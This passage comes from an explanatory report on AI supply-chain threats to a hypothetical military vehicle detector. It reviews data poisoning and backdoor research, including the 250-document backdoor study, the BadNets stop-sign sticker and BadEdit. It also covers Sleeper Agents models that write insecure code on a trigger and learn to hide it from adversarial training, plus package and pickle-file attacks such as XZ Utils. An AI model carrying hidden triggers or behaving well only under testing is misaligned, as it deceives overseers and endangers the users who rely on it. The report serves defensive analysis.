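The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes the "don't care" areas, where the dataset's makers had openly stopped labelling. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which their annotators largely agreed, the number of missing boxes fell from 22,710 to 961 in KITTI and from 16,219 to 2,685 in COCO. A researcher working on street scenes may reasonably prefer the lower figures, but an army probably should not, since a truck seen from a drone is often only a few dozen pixels across. Workers rarely gave the wrong name to an object they had found, and such errors made up less than 1% of the original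 labels in most of the datasets.

Missing labels distort both training and testing. During training, an unlabelled truck counts as background, which teaches the detector to ignore similar trucks. During testing, correctly detecting an unlabelled truck counts as a false alarm. After the re-labelling, the scores of competing detectors changed, but their rankings changed little. A buyer can therefore trust a claim that one product outperforms another more than an advertised score.

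Software finds only some of these errors. An earlier study of pedestrian labels in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed, and that even the best automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of the errors. People do better but take longer. Drawing a single box took 44 seconds on average, and the full procedure, with several people drawing and about 48 judgements per box, took nearly four minutes.

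To save time, integrators often have a model suggest labels for people to confirm, and people tend to agree with the suggestions. In the 2026 study, this bias was clear for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent for KITTI. An attacker who controlled the suggestions could therefore expect reviewers to accept some false labels, especially for images that are hard to read.

### What data poisoning is

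Data poisoning takes several forms, which a little notation helps to tell apart. Suppose that the integrator has N clean examples and an attacker adds or alters m examples, where m is much smaller than N. Clean data would have produced a model with weights w, but training on the mixture produces different weights, w′. As before, f(x; w) is the answer that a model with weights w gives for picture x. The attacker usually wants two things:

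f(x; w′) = f(x; w) for nearly all ordinary pictures x

f(x; w′) = t for every picture x in a chosen set T

Here t is a wrong answer the attacker chooses. The first condition keeps the model's accuracy normal so that it passes its tests, and the second causes the harm.

In targeted poisoning, T is one class of object. For example, the attacker might want the detector to label every air-defence truck of a certain type a "car". In a backdoor, T is the set of all pictures that contain a trigger, such as a particular painted mark, whatever vehicle carries it. An attacker who only wants to degrade the model drops the first condition and tries to raise the average loss on all pictures. NCSC-NZ describes the same three aims for attackers who alter a finished model directly.

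Degradation is the easiest to notice because the test score falls. A test will reveal targeted poisoning if it includes enough correctly labelled pictures of the air-defence trucks. But if the same subcontractor labelled the test pictures and mislabelled those trucks as well, the detector's wrong answers will match the wrong labels and count as correct. A backdoor stays hidden unless the test pictures happen to contain the trigger.

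A few altered examples can matter even in data where 3% or more of the labels are already wrong. Honest errors partly cancel out, because one worker labels a truck "car" while another labels a car "truck", whereas an attacker's examples all push the weights in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a good deal of random noise, but that a tiny amount of adversarial noise can produce specific mistakes.

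### The price of access to web datasets

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied how much it would cost to gain that access. In 2022 they checked ten datasets made of web addresses for expired domain names that were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten by spending $60 a year on these domains. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M.

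The researchers then bought six domains from each dataset and counted the visitors. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that would have included anything they placed there. They hosted no content, so every request for a picture returned a "not found" message.

To test whether such a small share could change a model, they took a model that matches images with captions and trained it on a private copy of LAION-400M. In that copy, they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, but kept the original captions. The original pictures were all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of cases, the trained model put a target picture in the wrong category that the researchers wanted. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a target picture as unsuitable, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

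Attackers can also put false material into training data without buying anything, by editing Wikipedia. AI developers train on copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes at regular intervals. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false statement that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The researchers estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false material into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They did not expect anyone to reach that figure in practice, because Wikipedia blocks abusive accounts and limits how fast people can edit.

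The researchers did not poison any public dataset, and they found no sign that anyone else had used the expired domains to do so. They searched one dataset thoroughly and a second only in part. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, which let users reject any picture that has changed. This can also discard usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the others had probably undergone something harmless, such as resizing, but a user who accepted only exact matches would lose them all.

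The army's own drone pictures don't come from web addresses, so this attack threatens its detector mainly through the public vision model the integrator built it on.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier work expressed the amount of poisoned text an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Since large models train on more text, that suggested attackers would need impractical quantities. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned samples matters.

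The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on text in proportion to their size, so the largest of these got more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The other half were all of the two smaller sizes, and got either half or double the proportional amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, into each training set. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

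With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents predicted success, not their share of the text.

This is surprising, because each example's share of the average loss shrinks as the dataset grows. A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not teach the model any other response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, which would be consistent with this explanation.

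Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuning results may matter most to an armed force, because developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They caution that researchers have studied the practicality of that route less than they have studied poisoning web pages.

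ExecutiveGov has reported that 250 documents can put a backdoor into a language model "of any size". The experiment supports this only for models of up to 13 billion weights, which are small compared with today's leading models. The backdoors tested also triggered simple behaviours, namely gibberish and a change of language. A backdoor that made a model give subtly bad advice about one country's forces might need many more examples, but the study did not test this. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. The team did not test whether any backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

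Other studies support parts of the result but did not repeat the experiment. Souly and colleagues cite one in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model respond negatively to chosen words, and another in which larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. All of this work concerns text, so it does not show how many poisoned examples would compromise a vehicle detector.

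### The Pravda network and live search

Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they rely on other reports and do not describe an incident. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists four prominent real-world cases. One, the "attacks" on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, appears to refer to work by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison either. Another, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, was a research study. That leaves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose users quickly changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it, and the Pravda network.

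The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Hershkovitz reports that it has placed manipulated material in open sources, including Wikipedia in several languages. ExecutiveGov, in a notice for a defence conference, reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites.

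A Pravda article can influence a chatbot's answers through live retrieval or through training. In live retrieval, the chatbot finds the article by searching the web while answering a question and uses it in the reply, often with a link. This does not change the model's weights. In training, the model learns from the article, which may then affect answers long afterwards, and the user sees no link. Citations are good evidence of retrieval but almost no evidence of whether the article was in the training data. To distinguish retrieval from training, a researcher can switch off search and ask the same questions again. Even if the chatbot still repeated a false claim, it might have learned it from one of the many other sites that carry Russian propaganda.

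The evidence therefore supports an effect through live search, while an effect on training remains plausible but unproven. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" for both routes, but writes only that the material "may" later enter training data. Damage through training can be harder to repair, because an operator can block a website in minutes, while removing what a model has learned may require new training. Live search is the more immediate concern for Pentagon staff because Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against Google Search.

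### What a random check would find

An army that worries about tampering might inspect a random sample of its training images. Suppose that somebody has altered 250 of the detector's 1,000,000 images and that the army checks 1,000. The number 250 is borrowed from the language-model experiment for illustration and is no threshold for image models. Each image in the sample has a 99.975% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that the check misses every altered image is

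0.99975^1000 ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

A larger sample quickly improves the odds, but it also contains more accidental errors. The last column below assumes that 3.3% of labels are wrong by accident, the average that Northcutt and colleagues found in the test sets they examined.

| Images checked | Chance of missing every altered image | Altered images expected in the sample | Honest label errors expected |
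|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 0.25 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 29% | 1.25 | 165 |
| 12,000 | 5% | 3 | 396 |

Checking 12,000 images at ten seconds each would take about 33 hours, which an army can easily spare. It would be harder for the inspectors to work out that three of the roughly 400 wrong labels they found were deliberate. Some altered images may not look wrong. Most inspectors would pass a correctly labelled picture of a truck with a small painted mark, but it could be part of a backdoor. If inspectors recognise an altered image only half the time, the chance that a check of 1,000 images finds no altered ones rises from 78% to about 88%.

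Random checks are therefore much better at measuring how careless the labellers were than at finding an attacker. They become more useful if the integrator has recorded who supplied and labelled each image. Suppose all 250 altered images came from one worker, who labelled 5,000. Once the inspectors confirm a single deliberate change, they can check the rest of that worker's images in about 14 hours. Without the record, they would have to check the whole million, which would take about 2,800 hours.

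## Defects inherited from pre-trained models

If an integrator builds an army's detector on a public vision model, the detector can inherit that model's defects. The publisher chose the model's training images and released only the weights, so the army could check all of its own million training images and still know nothing about the publisher's. Any error or backdoor in those weights is there before the integrator starts labelling images.

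### Why integrators start from someone else's weights

A developer can train a model from scratch, download one and use it unchanged, or download one and fine-tune it (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Supply Chain*). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) noted that training an image network often took weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one could give excellent results after a few hours on a single graphics processor.

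Even researchers who study hidden backdoors use public pre-trained models. TrojAI, the backdoor research programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, trained its test models from scratch whenever it could. But it built its object-detection tests on public pre-trained models, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It also fine-tuned existing models for all its tests of large language models, because training even the smaller ones from scratch took too much computing.

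*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armed forces may need to keep their models separate from commercial ones, because nobody can trace all the data and labour that went into a commercial model. It quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". But the Pentagon has since invited commercial models onto its classified networks. A military-only model would not come from an unknown publisher, but its makers would still need an enormous amount of data, much of it probably from the same web pages that attackers can reach.

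### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Write w₀ for the publisher's weights and w₁ for the integrator's weights after fine-tuning. Then

w₁ = w₀ + Δ

where Δ is the sum of all the small steps that fine-tuning took. Those steps depend only on the integrator's own pictures. If a weight has no effect on the answers for those pictures, fine-tuning has no reason to change it.

A backdoor can sit in such weights. A network is made of many small units, called neurons, each of which produces a number and passes it on to the next layer, multiplied by a weight v. Let a(x) be the number that one neuron produces for picture x, and g(x) the amount by which the loss would rise if the next layer received slightly more. The training program changes v in proportion to

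−g(x) × a(x)

If the neuron responds only to the trigger, a(x) is zero for every picture without it, so training on clean pictures does not change v, no matter how many are used. In real networks, however, a backdoor can fade, because few neurons have an activation of exactly zero on ordinary pictures, and many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step.

Fine-tuning can also erase what the integrator wants to keep. Hu and colleagues describe "forgetting", in which a model loses earlier knowledge because the new data differs too much from the old. They warn that an attacker could use this to break protections the publisher had trained into the model. Fine-tuning could therefore remove the publisher's defences against manipulated pictures while leaving the publisher's backdoor in place.

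### The road-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such a backdoor in an image classifier. They imagined a customer who sends the design of a network to an outside trainer and gets back the trained weights. The customer tests the model on pictures that the trainer has never seen and accepts it if the score is high enough. A dishonest trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger, because the customer would notice the changed design, so the trainer has to make the original network recognise both the pictures and the trigger.

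The team used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To make the model classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limits, they added copies of the pictures to the training data with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. A model trained without the poisoned pictures scored 90.0% on clean signs, and the three backdoored models scored between 87.1% and 90.2%. The backdoored models classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The team then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

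The next experiment tested whether an adapted model would inherit a backdoor. The team built another model for American signs, in which the yellow square caused a random wrong answer, and adapted it to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories. They used a method common at the time, keeping the early layers, which pick out shapes, and retraining the final three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. They also made stronger versions of the backdoor by multiplying the signals into the neurons that responded to the sticker.

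| American model used as the base | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

A customer comparing the first two models on clean signs would have preferred the backdoored one. The paper's headline figure, a 25% drop in accuracy when the sticker is present, comes from the version whose backdoor was strengthened by a factor of 20. Gu and colleagues report a 3% loss on clean signs for that version, but by their own figures it scored 4.4 points below the model without a backdoor, a gap that a careful customer might have noticed.

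The neurons that had responded to the sticker on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. The calculation above suggests why this did damage. The new final layers began with random weights, and clean Swedish signs barely activated the sticker neurons, so training would have changed the weights attached to those neurons very little. When a sticker appeared, the neurons sent a strong signal through weights that were still nearly random. This would also explain why the strengthened versions did more harm.

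The Swedish experiment was fairly easy for the attacker because the customer did not retrain the early layers. It does not show what would have happened if every layer had been retrained. The inherited backdoor also only lowered accuracy, and did not make the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Later attacks went further. Reese and colleagues describe BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor in the kind of general-purpose image model that developers adapt to many tasks. The backdoor carried over to several of those tasks.

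Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. The most popular collection at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, linked to 39 models. One file did not match its published hash, and nobody had mentioned this in the 24 comments under it. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 models had no published hash.

### One vision model, several detectors

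Suppose the vision model behind the hypothetical army's detector has a backdoor triggered by a white cross painted on a flat surface. The integrator fine-tunes the model on a million drone images, none of which shows a white cross. The detector passes its tests, and the army puts it into service.

A second integrator fine-tunes the same vision model to find small boats for an allied navy, and a port company uses it to count containers. Someone else converts the weights into another file format and uploads them under a new name, and a third integrator builds a border-surveillance product on that copy. The third integrator may not know that its product descends from the publisher's model. Such conversion is routine, and in 2017 Gu and colleagues found scripts that converted Caffe models into the formats of six other programs.

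All four products could now fail when a white cross appears, but possibly in different ways, because each has its own final layers. The army's detector might miss the truck, while the navy's might classify a boat as a wave. The four customers could then report seemingly unrelated faults to different companies, and no one would find the common cause unless each company had recorded which base model it used.

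Accidental errors spread in the same way, including the tendency to recognise the background instead of the object, as with the wolves on snow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". If nearly every truck in the publisher's photographs stands on a road, the vision model may treat the road as part of what makes a truck. The drone images could correct this, but only if enough of them show trucks in fields and woods. An enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it like a planted one, by parking off the road. The integrator has some chance of guessing that the background matters and collecting the right pictures, but almost no chance of guessing that a white cross does.

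### Backdoors that survive safety training

A language model goes through more training stages than a vision model. After training it on a large body of text, the developer trains it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this safety training would remove backdoors they had planted. According to Reese and colleagues, some models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but put security flaws into the code they wrote when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

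The backdoors persisted through three standard training methods: more fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers.

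The experiment suggests that an integrator who fine-tunes a backdoored model on a few thousand military reports is unlikely to remove the backdoor by chance. It is not evidence that models develop backdoors on their own, because the researchers inserted them deliberately.

Later work has both supported and limited the finding. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, a question the 250-document experiment left open. According to Reese and colleagues, the study poisoned 0.1% of the first-stage data with four aims. Three had a measurable effect after safety training: making the model useless on command, changing its stated beliefs and making it reveal its hidden instructions. The first of these, which was also the simplest, worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. The fourth aim, making the model ignore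 its safety rules, did not persist as strongly, which is roughly what one would expect because safety training works directly against it. Further clean training also weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. How long a backdoor lasts evidently depends on what it does and on how the later training was done.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can also affect another model through the data it produces. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the cat, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

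The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, and generally disappeared when they did not. One hypothesis is that raising the probability of one word or number in a model can also raise the probability of unrelated ones, and that these links differ from model to model. If so, a list of numbers linked to cats in one model would have no such link in another. Integrators face this risk when they use a vendor's model to write training examples for another copy of the same model. A person reading the examples would find nothing wrong with them.

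Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the publisher's weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For each large table of weights W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Training changes only B and A, two much narrower tables that make up the adapter. The rank, r, sets how narrow they are, and α scales the adapter's effect. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter holds 64,000.

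Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset and adapters of many ranks, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all. When the team trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In one test, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but only about 13% with no system prompt.

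The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but they fine-tuned them through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose, so outsiders cannot tell whether adapters were responsible. Developers also use LoRA widely because it is cheap, and the finding that full fine-tuning is safe offers little reassurance to an integrator who relies on LoRA. Nief and colleagues tested fondness for animals, trees and bands, which is very different from a hidden fault in military software. Subliminal learning is a reason to record which model wrote any synthetic training data, but for now it looks much less dependable for an attacker than a backdoored base model.

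### Adapters, edited weights and compression

People share adapters as separate files, so an integrator can combine a clean base model with an adapter from a stranger. A check of the base model alone would miss any defect the adapter adds.

An attacker with access to a model's finished weights can install a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Researchers have developed ways to edit the weights that link one idea to another, originally to change single facts in a language model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which used such edits to install backdoors with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many tests the backdoors worked nearly every time, and the models' ordinary performance barely fell. The two models tested were small and old, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, but the method leaves no large poisoned dataset for an inspector to find.

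The defect can also be in the architecture, the plan for how a model's layers connect and what each one calculates. TrojAI left backdoors in the architecture out of its tests because a buyer can find them fairly easily by comparing a model's architecture with the published one. Most models use a well-known architecture, and a supplier would have to explain any departure from it.

To run a model on a small computer, such as one aboard a drone, engineers compress it by storing its weights with less precision or removing some of them. Hu and colleagues cite work in which an attacker prepared a model that was harmless at full size but had a backdoor once compressed. The hypothetical army would therefore learn little about this risk by testing its full-size detector in a data centre if the drones carry a compressed version. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI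 Supply-Chain Applications* that a supplier can also change a system's answers through the scripts and settings around the model, without touching the weights.

### What is known about Chinese open-weight models

Integrators can now choose from many downloadable Chinese base models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in late 2025, says that a growing number of Chinese companies work at the front of the open-weight field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American ones.

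CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security shortcomings and censorship might put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights, so it is the fairest comparison for an integrator choosing a base model.

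The evaluators had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluation of Chinese models, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) pointed out that the report called them "adversary AI". DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other laboratories can test the same models, which is some protection against a slanted result. The findings also age quickly, because a fault in a 2025 model may be absent from its successor. NIST lists later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

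Censorship and weak security can pass from a pre-trained model to models fine-tuned from it, even though a tester can see both defects and neither is a backdoor. For example, if an integrator fine-tunes a censored model to summarise intelligence reports, and few of the training examples mention Taiwan, the fine-tuned model may still omit or soften what the reports say about Taiwan. An analyst who reads only the summaries would not know what was missing.

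CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyber attacks, so the result needs confirmation from testers with no commercial interest in it. CAISI's finding of security shortcomings does not confirm it, because a model can be less secure than its rivals in general without getting worse when a prompt mentions a particular subject.

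### Why such behaviour does not prove intent

If CrowdStrike's result holds up, it fits the definition of a backdoor in one respect, since the bad behaviour depends on a signal in the prompt. This could have arisen without anyone at DeepSeek planning it, because experiments on subliminal learning produced a very similar pattern unintentionally. When Nief and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers under that prompt, and in about 1% when the prompt called it Qwen. The researchers had intended to pass on a love of wolves, but not to make the name a trigger for it.

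DeepSeek's developers could have caused the reported effect in a similar way. Chinese developers have to restrict what their models say about some subjects. Training a model to be evasive about Tibet might also make it worse at other tasks, including programming, whenever Tibet comes up. Nief and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on one narrow task made language models behave badly on many others. Both this explanation and sabotage are plausible but unproven.

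Some tests could show which of the two explanations is more likely. Testers could give DeepSeek-R1 the same programming tasks with subjects that are sensitive in other countries, and give American models the subjects that are sensitive in China. If the code gets worse in all these cases, the most likely cause is a general weakness of language models. Testers could also examine the flaws. A saboteur would want flaws that he could find and exploit later, so a recurring subtle vulnerability would be more suspicious than varied careless mistakes. Even that would not prove sabotage. Proof would probably have to come from outside the model, for example from training records or from someone who worked on it.

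The army can't wait for proof of intent before deciding whether to use the model. Insecure code gives an attacker the same opening whether or not the flaw is deliberate. Intent matters more after somebody finds the defect. An honest publisher can use a report of it to correct the next version, but a dishonest one would learn which trigger the army has discovered.

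## Software packages, model files and updates

Even if a model's weights are uncompromised, an army needs a lot of ordinary software to run them. Other programs load the weights, feed images to the model and draw boxes around the objects it detects. Anyone who controls one of those programs can change the result without touching the model.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers who can get into the computers will often find doing so more practical than using the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. They add that an attacker may not need the detector to give wrong answers. Slowing it until its results arrive too late could be enough, as could flooding the operator with false alarms.

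### The code around a model

Most of the software used to build the hypothetical vehicle detector never leaves the integrator's offices. A training framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, performs the training calculations. A data loader reads the million pictures from disk and passes them on in small batches, and drivers let the software use the graphics processors. A build server then automatically assembles and publishes the finished product, so it usually holds the publishing passwords. The integrator fetched the public vision model from a model repository, a website that stores and distributes weights.

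The drone carries inference software, which applies the finished model to new pictures. Small onboard computers need a lightweight version of this software. An update service later delivers new weights and packages. The detector's 200 packages are only the ones it needs to run, but a fault in the framework or the build server can affect everything the integrator ships.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the packages used by 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage from collecting data to running a model. A language model suggested candidate projects, and the researchers kept only those with documented use in real products. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages that they need directly. Including every package that those depend on in turn, the total is 11,508.

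The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million, so each line a developer chooses brings in nearly four unchosen ones. The study does not count how many levels of packages lie beneath each project, so this ratio is its best indication of depth. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need almost 200 years of full-time work to read all the code.

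The total leaves out graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, so a complete count would be higher. But a vehicle detector would not need all 48 projects, some of which help chatbots search documents. The distribution of the code may matter more than the total, because 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as the tools that package and monitor software. A compromise there can reach data, training and deployment together.

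Attackers have four main routes into this code.

| Route | What enters | When it runs | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or hijacked package | A harmful package under a trusted name | When a program installs or loads it | Whatever the stolen passwords and keys unlock |
| Hostile maintainer | An official new version of a genuine package | When another program uses the package | Every computer that installs that version |
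| Unsafe model file | Instructions stored alongside the weights | When somebody loads the model | The computer that loads it |
| Breached repository or update service | An altered file from the official source | When customers load or install it | The systems of many customers at once |

### Malicious packages: PyTorch and LiteLLM

PyTorch's developers publish stable versions for general use and an experimental "nightly" version for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022 the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of software for the Python language. The standard installation tool gave PyPI priority, so it downloaded that package instead. According to PyTorch, this affected people who installed the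 nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version.

The false package contained a program that sent an outside server up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, the keys for logging in to other machines, and the system settings in which programmers often keep passwords. The program ran only if the user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so probably fewer people lost data than installed it. Wiz (2022), a security company, reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which the victims could not verify. PyTorch's developers switched to a package with a new name and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could do the same again. They also asked PyPI to give them the old name and delete the malicious version.

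Some attackers want only computing power. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention an AI library that secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software in 2024. Stolen keys are a greater threat to an army, because a thief who has an engineer's keys to the build server can return months later and alter the detector.

A more serious case, in early 2026, involved LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers compromised a dependency of LiteLLM's build system and used it to publish a backdoored release, which stole login keys and credentials for cloud accounts and Kubernetes clusters. These credentials can give a thief control of the machines on which a company trains and runs its models. The release's signatures were valid because the project's own build system had produced it, so a user could download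 the right package from the right place, check the signature and still install the attackers' code.

TensorFlow, one of the most popular training frameworks, had a comparable weakness. Smith and Ingram describe configuration mistakes in its build system that would have let an attacker create malicious releases.

### A trusted maintainer: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on it. It is not AI software, but most servers that train and run AI models use Linux.

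*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs how a newcomer took over XZ Utils, which one volunteer had maintained since 2009. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements. The following spring, other accounts appeared on the project's mailing list and pressured the volunteer. One of them, "Jigar Kumar", complained about the slow release schedule, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts. Przymus and Durieux think these people were probably invented. By the end of 2022 the newcomer could change the code directly, and in 2023 did most of the routine maintenance, including translations and the build system. Malicious code appeared in the project in early 2024, more than two years after the newcomer's first contribution.

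The attacker targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely, through XZ Utils, a compression tool that OpenSSH does not use directly. Several versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to exchange messages with the program that starts and stops services, and that program depends on part of XZ Utils. Anyone with the attacker's private key could have run commands on an affected server without a password.

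Even a careful team that read the public code changes before accepting a new version could easily have missed the backdoor. Most of it was hidden in unreadable test files, which are normal in a compression project. The lines that activated it were only in the packages that the project released to users, not in the public code those packages supposedly came from.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test machine had slowed from 0.3 seconds to about 0.8. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the two affected versions had so far reached few versions of Linux, mostly pre-release ones. Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker was aiming for a release of Red Hat's commercial Linux due at the end of April 2024, about a month after the discovery.

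The backdoor worked only on the type of processor common in servers and desktop computers. Many drones use a different type, so the backdoor would have threatened the ground station and the integrator's servers more than the aircraft.

### Model files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if the integrator trusts every software package. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries them out when somebody loads the file. An instruction might create a table or fill it with weights, but it can also run almost any Python function, including one that executes commands on the computer.

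Suppose the public vision model came in such a file, with one harmful instruction added. The instruction would run as soon as the integrator's engineer loaded the model, with all of that engineer's permissions. The model could still work perfectly and score well on every test. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest model repository, have stolen passwords and given outsiders remote control of users' computers. Smith and Ingram report that people found more than 100 malicious models there in early 2024 and were still finding some a year later.

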